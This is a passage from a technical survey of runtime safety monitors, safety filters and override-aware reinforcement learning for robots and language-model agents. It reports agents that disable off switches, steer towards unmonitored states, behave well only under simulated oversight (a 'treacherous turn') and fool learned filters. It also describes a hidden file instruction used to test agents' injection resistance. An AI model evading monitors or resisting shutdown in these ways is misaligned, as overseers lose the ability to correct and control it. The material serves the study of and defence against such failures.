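Robust filters allow for error explicitly. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a range of possible plant models from data and blocks policies that would be unsafe under any of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to continuous motion. The guarantees hold with a stated probability. Curi and colleagues limit theirs to a finite number of steps because unbounded noise will generally push a system out of any bounded safe set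 eventually. An agent that stays near the edge gives the noise more chances to do this.

Robust filters are restrictive at first and loosen as data accumulate. Loosening recovers performance, but it violates the theorem's assumption that the filter is fixed, and each time it happens it lets the agent move outwards.

A designer could also limit the time an agent spends near the threshold. The monitor would count the checks at which the system is within, say, 2 m of the threshold, and the safety controller would keep control once that count passed 1 percent of all checks. A monitor that watched only for repeated recoveries, as the 2017 ASTM standard suggested, would miss an agent that stays just inside the threshold.

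The agent would probably use up this allowance as well. The allowance is a budget for time near the threshold, so by Fan and colleagues' theorem the best permitted policy uses all of it whenever closeness earns reward. But the designer would know the exposure in advance and could set the margin accordingly. In the earlier example, the exposure would be at most about ten times that of the cautious controller, instead of 600 times. The drawback is that the allowance could run out in the middle of a task, and a patrol drone would then have to land or fly home even though it had broken no safety limit.

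## Harms the monitor does not measure

An optimizing agent that works at the edge of its constraints also exposes gaps in them. The Simplex proof holds when engineers choose the constraints badly, so the agent can satisfy every constraint and still do harm, even with a perfect monitor and exact sensors.

### A car that saves time by making others brake

Suppose the example car is waiting to join a main road where traffic travels at 20 m/s. Its monitor enforces one constraint, that the car must not collide with another vehicle. The monitor assumes that other drivers react within one second and can then brake at 5 m/s².

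The car pulls out from rest at 3 m/s². While the approaching driver reacts, the gap between the two cars shrinks by 20 − 1.5 = 18.5 m. The approaching car is then 17 m/s faster, and if its driver brakes at *b*, the gap shrinks by another 17²/(2(3 + b)) before the speeds match. The smallest gap that avoids a collision, in metres, is therefore

18.5 + 144.5/(3 + b).

The monitor permits any gap longer than 37 m, which is enough if the other driver brakes at the full 5 m/s². A considerate driver would wait for a gap of 67 m, so that the other driver would not have to brake at all.

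Vehicles travelling two seconds apart leave gaps of 40 m. The car can pull out between any two of them, forcing the driver behind to brake at about 3.7 m/s² and slow to 11 m/s. A considerate driver would wait half a minute for 15 vehicles to pass, but the agent hardly waits. Training the agent to make journeys short will favour pulling out. Drivers further back also have to brake, and if two of them collide, the monitor detects no violation because the car it monitors has not hit anything.

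The designers could add a constraint that nobody else may have to brake harder than 1 m/s², which raises the smallest gap to 55 m. But the reward still favours saving time, so the agent will learn other ways to save time that the constraints permit, such as blocking a junction or cutting through a residential street. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem, known as Goodhart's law. An easily measured proxy for harm may track real harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimizes against the proxy. Among human drivers, a collision-free record is a fair sign of considerate driving because people have other reasons to be considerate, whereas the agent has only its reward formula.

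Monitors for self-driving cars mostly check the car's own safety. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work concentrates on avoiding collisions, staying on drivable ground and checking whether the next manoeuvre is feasible. The framework also checks that, after a command, the car can still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and complete the mission within its remaining budget. None of these checks would protect another driver who has to brake because of the car's manoeuvre.

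There is some evidence that software agents blocked from one harmful route take another. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, reports an experiment with agents that carry out transactions. Even when 94 percent of unsafe actions were blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. The result comes from a single study and needs replication.

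### When the harmful variable is missing

The car's designers could at least measure how hard other drivers brake, but in other cases the harm depends on something the monitor has no data about. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps a company's disks below 80 percent full. It finds a backup disk at 95 percent, with a folder named "active". The agent assumes the folder holds backups in progress and deletes the contents, which are the database's only restore points. The command is correctly written, the agent has permission to run it, and it matches the approved patterns, but whether it is harmful depends on what the files are for.

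A better-calibrated monitor would not help here. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit for two situations that require different safe decisions:

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here α is the monitor's chance of permitting something unsafe, β is its chance of refusing something useful, and δ measures how well its data distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the monitor receives only the deletion command, δ is 0. A monitor that wrongly permits 1 percent of harmful deletions must then refuse at least 99 percent of the harmless ones that look the same. It can refuse fewer of these without permitting more harmful deletions only if it measures more.

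### Harm that builds up in permitted steps

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, describe an agent that organizes medical evacuations for an army. It makes four requests:

1. It obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft.
2. It plans a route across the front line, which is lawful for a protected flight.
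3. It amends the cargo list. The cargo field still reads "cargo", but the accompanying text mentions ammunition.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

Each request is acceptable by itself, but together they send ammunition across the front under a medical emblem, which is improper use of the emblem. A monitor can block the fourth request only if it has a record of the marking, processes the text and tracks the aircraft's position.

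Simplex can mathematically account for harm that accumulates over many actions if the state includes the relevant history. If an agent may transfer up to £1,000 at a time, a monitor that checks each transfer separately will accept a hundred transfers totalling £100,000. If the state includes the day's total and the constraint set limits it to £10,000, the monitor will refuse the eleventh transfer of £1,000. It is hard to know in advance which totals and sequences to track, and chatbot filters usually track none. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) compares such filters to rough safe sets with no mechanism for staying invariant from one turn of a conversation to the next.

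Kekatos and colleagues' monitor records places, the order of events and the content of texts. It tests each request on a copy of its world model before the request takes effect. In simulation, a planner with no knowledge of the rules reached a forbidden state in most missions without the monitor and in none with it. The agent still reached an acceptable outcome in about four-fifths of the episodes in which the monitor refused a request. When Kekatos and colleagues removed one or two of these three kinds of evidence, a substantial share of attacks succeeded. They also found that the protection fails if the monitor does not observe all of the agent's tools.

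Accumulation is harder to detect when several controllers contribute to it. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, review telephone networks in which one AI controller raises throughput and resource use while another cuts the available resources to save energy. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they can degrade the service. Belter and Głąbowski find no existing mechanism for assuring such combinations at runtime. Giving each controller its own Simplex monitor would not provide that assurance, because no monitor would have the whole network as its plant.

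### Domains with no known safe set

Auto GCAS can protect a pilot because engineers know how an F-16 moves and have a manoeuvre that gets it away from the ground, so they can work out which states are recoverable. For an agent that sends messages, moves money or changes servers, engineers may have neither a predictive model nor a recovery action. To predict the effect of an email, the monitor would need a model of the person who reads it, and once that person has read it, no recovery action can undo that. Under the ASTM standard's coverage rule, designers would have to prohibit operation wherever no recovery works, which could exclude much of the agent's intended work.

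Halting is not always a safe recovery, because some states are safe to pass through but dangerous to stop in. Examples include a car on a railway crossing, a server whose old firewall rules the agent has deleted before installing the new ones, and a payment that has left one account without reaching the other. Halting also cannot undo what has already happened. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) points out that a person's rejection of an action has no effect once the agent has delivered the email or captured the payment.

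*Revisable by Design*, a 2026 theory of agent execution, sorts actions by how reversible they are. Some change nothing outside the agent, some can be compensated for, and some are irreversible. A refund compensates for a payment but doesn't restore the time the payer went without the money. Monitors rarely have information about reversibility. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that tool labels under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software, do not directly declare how to reverse an action, what reversing it costs or who may do it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability, and that rollback of outside effects was rarer still.

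*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets out the conditions that recovery actions depend on. Compensation works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds. Retrying is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not take effect, or if repeating it does no harm. Otherwise, an agent restored from an earlier checkpoint may pay the same bill twice.

A database can cancel a half-finished transaction exactly, but an aircraft cannot return to the state it was in a second ago. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system called Cordon that extends this kind of cancellation to whole tasks. The agent works on a shadow copy, and its outgoing effects wait in an outbox until they pass validation, so it can be stopped safely at any time before then. This suits a task such as reorganizing files, but an agent negotiating by email must release each message before it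 can get a reply.

Simplex needs a list of harms, a model of consequences and a recovery, and many software tasks lack these. It can work without a list of the agent's possible failures because its proof holds for any command. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, instead attributes the difficulty to the agent, because nobody can list its possible failures at design time. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats adapting safety concepts like Simplex to language-model agents as an open question.

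### Runtime assurance for language-model agents

The closest counterpart to a Simplex theorem comes from Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*. Their agents act through tool calls, which are requests to run a program, such as one that deletes a file. Engineers describe the agent's situation by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether it has permission to write files, and mark some combinations as unsafe. The filter permits certain types of call in each state. Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of harm within *k* calls from state *s*, whatever controller sits behind the filter. Then

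V_k(s) = max over permitted *a* of [sum over *s′* of P(s′ | s, a) · V_(k−1)(s′)],

where V is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 once the agent has halted. The probabilities P are unknown, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs of ordinary operation and then assume the worst values that the logs do not rule out. If the logs contain too few examples of a call, it might have any outcome on the engineers' list of possible outcomes, so the filter can block the call because one of them leads to harm.

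In a simulated file system, the logs contained no harmful sequences. A filter based directly on those logs certified zero risk, but an adversary then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter stopped the adversary while prohibiting only 4.2 percent of the combinations of state and call. They then tested it on one scripted agent and six configurations of small language models. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete production logs and email them out. Without the filter, harm occurred in up to 84.7 percent of a controller's episodes. With it, no harm occurred in 1,050 episodes. The filter also raised one model's success rate from 3.3 to 38.7 percent, because after a refusal the model went back to get a confirmation it had skipped.

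The theorem covers agents far more capable than these, but only for the harms that the engineers' facts describe. The engineers can use the logs to show that their list of facts is inadequate, but not to prove that it is complete. Baheri and Wei also assume that halting is safe from every state that is not already unsafe. That is reasonable in their file system, but it excludes the railway crossing and the half-configured server.

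Wan and colleagues address a weakness that an optimizer could exploit by trying repeatedly. Suppose a monitor tests each proposal and wrongly accepts 5 percent of the unsafe ones. If its errors are independent, an agent that keeps making unsafe proposals has a 40 percent chance of getting one accepted within 10 attempts and a 92 percent chance within 50. Wan and colleagues instead fix the whole set of permitted actions without reference to the agent's proposals. They prove that the worst any agent can then do is find an unsafe action in that set, if there is one. This bounds the risk over a whole task regardless of the agent. They take the definition of harm and a certified fallback as given, and assume that no route bypasses the monitor.

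To prevent harms like the deleted backups, He and Yu have a panel of language models vote on each change to a cloud system, with each model given a different role, such as security auditor or database administrator. On test cases with a clear answer, the panel approved 0.3 percent of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5 percent for a single model. He and Yu do not aim to prove that approved changes are safe. If the panel approved unsafe changes at the 0.3 percent rate and its errors were independent, an agent that made 200 different unsafe proposals would have a 45 percent chance of getting at least one approved.

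Work on industrial plants is more cautious. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the advice that language models give to plant operators. A model may correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a reactor and still recommend a step that relies on a faulty flow meter or exceeds its authority. Advice that fails any of the main checks is ineligible, whatever its other merits. Misra and colleagues state that their framework "does not inherit the formal safety guarantees" of runtime assurance. GURU, by Grosvenor and colleagues, does use the Simplex pattern and lets a validated physics solver or algorithm decide. That is possible for airflow and orbits because the physics is known, but they still count several of the mechanisms needed for reactor control as research targets.

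Other researchers apply control theory to the text itself. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) defines a safe set over an AI agent's internal representations and looks for actions that keep the agent inside that set, instead of having it refuse. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses barrier functions to steer a model's internal state towards a region learned from examples of safe text. The paper disclaims any worst-case guarantee, because the examples are finite and a state that looks safe can still lead to unsafe text.

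| Work | What the monitor checks | Fallback | Proved or tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baheri and Wei | True-or-false facts and the type of each call | Refuse, or halt and hand over to a person | Proved bound on the probability of harm, if halting is safe; tested in a sandbox |
| Wan and colleagues | Whether an action is in a certified set | Separately certified recovery, taken as given | Proved for any source of proposals |
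| Kekatos and colleagues | Places, order of events and text | Refuse the call before it takes effect | Tested in simulation |
| He and Yu | A panel's votes on a proposed change | Leave the system unchanged | Checkable that only approved changes run; their safety only tested |
| Misra and colleagues | Advice, against rules for one plant | Holding, verifying or escalating counts as valid advice | Offline evaluation, no guarantee |
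| *BarrierSteer* | The model's internal state | Steer towards a learned safe region | No worst-case guarantee |

Where the fallback is a refusal or a halt, it prevents the next action but does nothing about the effects of earlier ones.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the problem of specification

One response to these gaps is to build better models of the world and state more precisely what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three components: a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves, under the world model, that the system meets the specification. The first two correspond to the plant model and constraint set in Simplex.

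They mainly argue that testing cannot rule out failures the testers did not find, especially if a system behaves differently under test. They compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. They also expect much of the work to be needed only once, since developers could check new systems against the same specification.

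Dalrymple and colleagues answer the common objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The model therefore has to be very accurate. With an ε of one in a thousand, the assured probability over 1,000 steps is only 37 percent, and reaching 99.9 percent takes an ε of one in a million. They add that an AI capable of reliably carrying out complicated dangerous plans would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible, though people might still be unable to read and check such a model.

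Progress on world models has been slow. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists them as a priority but says verifiable ones "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a formally checkable abstraction of it, but it offers a research programme rather than a finished method.

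The more serious objection is that specifications are hard to write. Even with a perfect world model and a flawless proof, the car at the junction would still force others to brake, because its specification covers only collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications get harder to write as a system's tasks become more open-ended. To forbid a chatbot from giving harmful advice, for example, someone has to define harm and predict what people will do with the advice. Translating a specification into formal language also introduces errors. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues review, only 25 to 34 percent of language models' translations into a planning language had the right meaning. Zheng and colleagues also list writing specifications as an open challenge for physical systems.

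Dalrymple and colleagues argue that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI can help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates disagree. Comparing specifications this way should uncover many omissions, but someone still has to recognize each one as a harm. They also recommend starting with narrow properties, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. For systems that cannot simply be switched off, such as a moving car, they call for a trustworthy backup, but they do not explain how to build one for an agent whose actions cannot be undone.

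The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to put these ideas into practice, with Dalrymple as its first director. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. The programme shifted its effort to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann sets out the revised plan of May 2026, which makes cybersecurity the first application. The original plan was made in the hope of a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann judges that timely international agreement on this has become less likely.

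The plan still envisages physical systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour is certified. Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and writes that trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must check carefully. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids. Engineers can write down which connections a firewall should allow, so a firewall avoids most of the specification problem a general-purpose assistant would face.

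## Whether a trained agent learns to avoid being overridden

Even a monitor with well-chosen constraints will override an agent many times while the agent is learning. Each override changes what happens next, and therefore the data the agent trains on. The agent may learn to stay clear of danger, learn to go where the monitor is weak, or learn nothing about overrides. For simple agents, theory can predict which of these will happen, and the outcome depends on a detail of the training algorithm that a designer could easily overlook.

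### Decision processes with modified actions

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, a reward formula and the discount factor γ. The model assumes that the plant carries out whatever action the policy picks, which is false if a monitor can replace the action. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, therefore add a rule

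P_A(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that the plant executes action *a* in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. Without a monitor, P_A is the policy's own probability of choosing *a*. With a Simplex monitor, P_A expresses the switching rule.

The rule can depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in other states, so the model also covers an overseer who inspects the agent's neural network or tests the agent in a simulator before letting it proceed. It also covers damage, such as a worn actuator that no longer performs some actions reliably.

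Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a policy can get around overrides that reduce its reward. The first is to steer towards states where oversight is less restrictive, and a learning algorithm that prefers such policies has an adversarial state incentive. For the delivery drone whose monitor needs satellite positioning, the gorge without a signal is such a state. An agent can also reach one by disabling its off switch before anyone can press it.

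An algorithm has an adversarial policy incentive if it shapes the policy itself so that the overseer lets the agent's action through. The agent might choose actions that do not trigger the filter, or its network might develop a structure that looks harmless on inspection. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to defeat a learned action filter by producing adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a neural network.

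The word "adversarial" suggests more than the definitions require. A car that learns to slow down early because late braking always triggers an override is also moving towards states with less restrictive oversight. The reward formula scores avoiding the danger and avoiding the monitor in the same way, so training favours whichever gives up less reward.

### How the update rule decides

Many algorithms keep a table Q(s, a) of the estimated return from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, the algorithm adjusts the entry for the action that the plant executed:

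Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[target − Q(s, a)],

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the adjustment. The target is the reward *r* just received plus the discounted value of the next state *s′*. Langlois and Everitt compare three algorithms that differ only in the next action *a′* they use to value *s′*. (Sarsa is short for state, action, reward, state, action.)

| Algorithm | Target | Next action *a′* |
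|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) | The action with the highest entry in the table |
| Virtual Sarsa | r + γQ(s′, a′) | A sample from the agent's own policy, whether or not the plant executes it |
| Empirical Sarsa | r + γQ(s′, a′) | The action the plant executes in *s′*, after any override |

Suppose the agent's preferred action in *s′* would earn 3, but the monitor nearly always replaces it with one that earns −3. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa value *s′* at about 3 because their update targets don't include the override. Empirical Sarsa values it at nearly −3 and will avoid *s′* if it can. But once in *s′*, even empirical Sarsa picks the action with the highest Q-value, which is the one the monitor nearly always replaces. Empirical Sarsa therefore has the state incentive but not the policy incentive, because its Q-values account for overrides at later steps but not at the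 current one.

Langlois and Everitt prove that, for any override rule P_A, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the best policy for the same world without overrides, as long as the plant keeps executing every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa converges if its equations have a solution, but Langlois and Everitt construct a case with no solution. Earlier researchers thought an algorithm's response to overrides depended on whether it learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or about another one (off-policy). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

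Direct reward maximization does not use the table. An evolution strategy, for example, runs many slightly different policies and shifts towards those with the highest total reward. It does not use information about how the reward came about, so the effect of an override counts like any other effect, which gives it both incentives.

### The simulation-oversight experiment

In Langlois and Everitt's main experiment, a supervisor judges an agent by simulating it. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task as intended, exploit a flaw in the reward formula, or abort.

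| | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| In simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| In reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs the agent's policy on the simulated task. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort. Langlois and Everitt trained each of four algorithms 100 times, for ten million steps each time. For each algorithm, all 100 runs ended in the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

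| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task as intended would average 1.8. Q-learning started with this behaviour but abandoned it for one that earned far less, because it updates the table entry for the action the plant executed rather than the one the agent chose. When the supervisor forces an abort, the −3 goes into the entry for aborting. The entry for exploiting changes only when an exploit goes through, which still happens because the agent sometimes acts at random during training and about 7 percent of its simulated runs come out clean. Each time, the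 entry moves towards 3.

Empirical Sarsa learned that operating in reality ends in a forced abort, so it chose the simulation, where nobody intervenes. The evolution strategy needed far more training data but found the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flawed reward formula when in reality. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates only until it can gain by defecting. They consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because these agents make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

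That is a good reason to prefer these agents during development. In service, however, they would propose the forbidden action every time, so the safety controller would often have to take over.

The evolution strategy's trick would not work on a Simplex monitor, because the monitor does not rely on predicting that the complex controller will behave well. The trick could undermine decisions that depend on such a prediction, like approving an agent for service because it behaved well in tests.

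### The off switch and the whisky

The same four algorithms also trained in two small grid worlds adapted from earlier safety benchmarks. In the first, the route to the goal passes through a square where a supervisor may permanently stop the agent, unless the agent has first pressed a button that disables the off switch. In the second, a bottle of whisky stands on the direct route to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but from then on the agent's choice is replaced 90 percent of the time by a random action, which usually leads away from the goal.

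| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

None of the four does what a designer would want in both worlds. The supervisor and the whisky both replace the agent's actions, and each algorithm either takes such replacements into account or does not. Ignoring overrides therefore also means ignoring self-damage. (Virtual Sarsa was the least settled of the four, and some of its runs in the off-switch world fluctuated between strategies during training.)

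The designer can train an agent to avoid getting drunk but ignore a supervisor's overrides by changing which action the training program records. If the program records the action the agent chose when drunkenness makes it stumble, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the bottle. If the program records the executed action when the supervisor intervenes, Q-learning continues to ignore the supervisor. This works only when the replacement action depends on just the state and the agent's choice in that state, so it would not work for a supervisor who simulates the whole policy. The designer also has to decide in advance which kinds of interference the agent should learn about.

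Anyone training an agent behind a safety filter must decide whether to record the action the agent proposed or the action that was executed. In Oh and colleagues' theorem on perfect filters, the agent is credited with the action it proposed, so the filter is part of its environment. Q-learning would then fully account for the filter's effects. The claim that Q-learning ignores overrides is true only if the program records executed actions.

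### Safe interruptibility

An early proposal by Stuart Armstrong was to keep agents indifferent to interruption by compensating them with extra reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) instead formally defined what it means to interrupt a learning agent safely. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in to keep it dry. Outdoor work therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, and the operator has unintentionally changed its task.

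Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in its world. The interrupted agent follows

θI·π_INT + (1 − θI)·π,

where π is its own policy, π_INT is the policy the operator imposes, *I* (between 0 and 1) expresses how far the situation calls for interruption, and θ is a cap on the probability that an interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions while it learns, π approaches the best policy for a world without any. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, classes this as one part of corrigibility, the property of letting one's makers correct what they see as their mistakes.

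Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not, although a modified version, virtual Sarsa, is. They also construct an idealized agent that no real computer could run. It learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable world and is safely interruptible in a slightly weaker sense. Great capability therefore does not by itself make an agent resist interruption.

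The proofs need θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, to stay below 1 during learning, because an agent that is always stopped at the same point never discovers where its own action would have led. θ may rise towards 1 over time. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, an interruption fails with probability *c*/log *t* at step *t*, with *c* ≤ 1. If *c* = 1, about 7 percent of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but a Simplex monitor on a real machine has to stop every unsafe command. The table entry for a command that is always blocked keeps its arbitrary starting value, and the convergence proofs no longer apply.

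Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward formula is correct and that only the interruptions distort it, but engineers often install a monitor because they doubt the formula.

The main objection is that an agent that takes no account of overrides also has no reason to preserve them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) places safe interruptibility among methods based on indifference, and describes Q-learning as "ignorant" because it behaves as if nobody will ever change its policy. It adds that indifference and ignorance are equivalent in a certain sense. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows the weakness of a simple version of Armstrong's compensation method, which gives the agent, on shutdown, the reward it expected from continuing. The agent accepts shutdown if bypassing the shutdown button would reduce its reward at all, but bypasses the button if doing so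 would add even a trivial amount, for instance because the button's hardware is useful for something else. A complex controller that shares a processor with its monitor could have this incentive to bypass it, since using the monitor's computing time might slightly improve the controller's plans.

### Deferring because the override is informative

The alternative is to give the agent a reason to want the override. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that is trying to serve a person but is unsure what the person wants. It is considering an action worth *U* to the person, and has three options:

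- act at once, bypassing the off switch, which yields *U*;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 70 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 30 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the robot waits and the person decides correctly, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 7. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is the difference, 6. In general it is

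Δ = E[p(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E denotes an average over the robot's beliefs and p(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person is rational, and is positive if the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible. The result depends on the switch carrying information. If the robot regards being switched off as a random event, like a lightning strike, waiting is never better than the best of the other two options.

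The robot's tolerance for human error depends on how sure it is that its action is good. In the example, waiting remains the best option as long as the person decides wrongly less than 46 percent of the time. If the robot were 99 percent sure that the action was good, the limit would be about 2 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to several models of imperfect human reasoning, and finds that the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what people want. But a robot that is too uncertain is of little use to them, and this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

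The monitor in a runtime-assurance system often overrides harmless commands to be on the safe side. An agent reasoning as in the off-switch game would count those overrides as mistakes. The more confident it became in its own judgement, the fewer such mistakes would be enough to make bypassing the monitor worthwhile. A monitor's caution helps the Simplex proof, but it would weaken this agent's reason to defer.

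Carey's main objection is that the argument fails if the robot's model of its own uncertainty is wrong. In his example, a programming error gives the robot's reward formula the wrong sign in 10 percent of cases. The robot allows for two possible sets of human preferences, but the faulty formula ranks the harmful action highest under both. The person's instruction to shut down therefore gives the robot no information that would change its choice, so it carries on. In 5 percent of cases the person loses 50 as a result, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The person can never gain more than 2, so the robot is not worth using whatever instructions the person gives.

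If the engineers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, the person can secure an average of 0.9. Carey concludes that safety should rest on a weaker assumption, such as that one small verified module works, rather than on an entire set of beliefs and values being right. Simplex follows the same reasoning. But the hard-coded shutdown no longer prevents the expected loss when Carey lets the robot avoid the situation in which the button works, because the faulty robot does avoid it.

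Even without errors, deference needs favourable conditions. A theorem in *Human Control* (2023) shows that an agent uncertain about its objective shuts down when it should, but it assumes, among other things, that people never request an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what they have observed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that if a robot can learn about the person's wishes in some other way, it may do better to disable the off switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

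### Policy gradients and planning

The convergence proofs apply to agents that store a separate table entry for every state and action. Robots need neural networks, in which an adjustment for one state also changes the estimates for others, so the proofs do not apply to them. Many robot controllers also learn by policy gradient methods, such as the PPO that Hamilton and colleagues used in their docking experiments. These methods directly raise the probability of actions that led to high returns.

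Langlois and Everitt tested the simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, on a choice among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The override rule tended to execute whichever actions the policy made least likely, so a policy could earn reward by favouring the action worth −1. The evolution strategy learned to do this and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always chose the action worth 1 and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the actions worth 1 and 0 and averaged −0.54, which was worse than ignoring the rule. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

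By the ordinary theory of policy gradients, if the training program records the agent's proposals, and overrides depend only on the state and the proposal, the monitor is mathematically part of the plant. Training then improves the actual return, including the effect of the overrides, and both incentives reappear. A Simplex monitor meets this description. Hamilton and colleagues recorded proposals in two of their three configurations with an override. Recording the substitute actions instead did not solve the problem, because it left their pendulum agents dependent on the override. An engineer who trains a controller with PPO behind a monitor should therefore expect the controller to adapt to the monitor, and cannot rely on the results for Q-learning.

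How a planning agent responds to overrides depends on its model of the plant. If the model includes the switching rule, the planner predicts the overrides and will choose a route through the gorge if that scores best. If the model leaves out the monitor, the planner behaves like Q-learning and may propose the same blocked command again after every override. Leaving out the monitor takes care when the agent learns its model from experience, because a model trained to predict motion from proposed commands will also capture what the monitor does to those commands.

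### Language models that recognize tests

An engineer might keep a controller from learning to avoid overrides by adding the monitor after training. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, the training process is usually an agent and the policy it produces is not, because a policy with fixed weights does not adapt to new consequences. A controller with fixed weights therefore cannot learn to avoid a monitor added after training.

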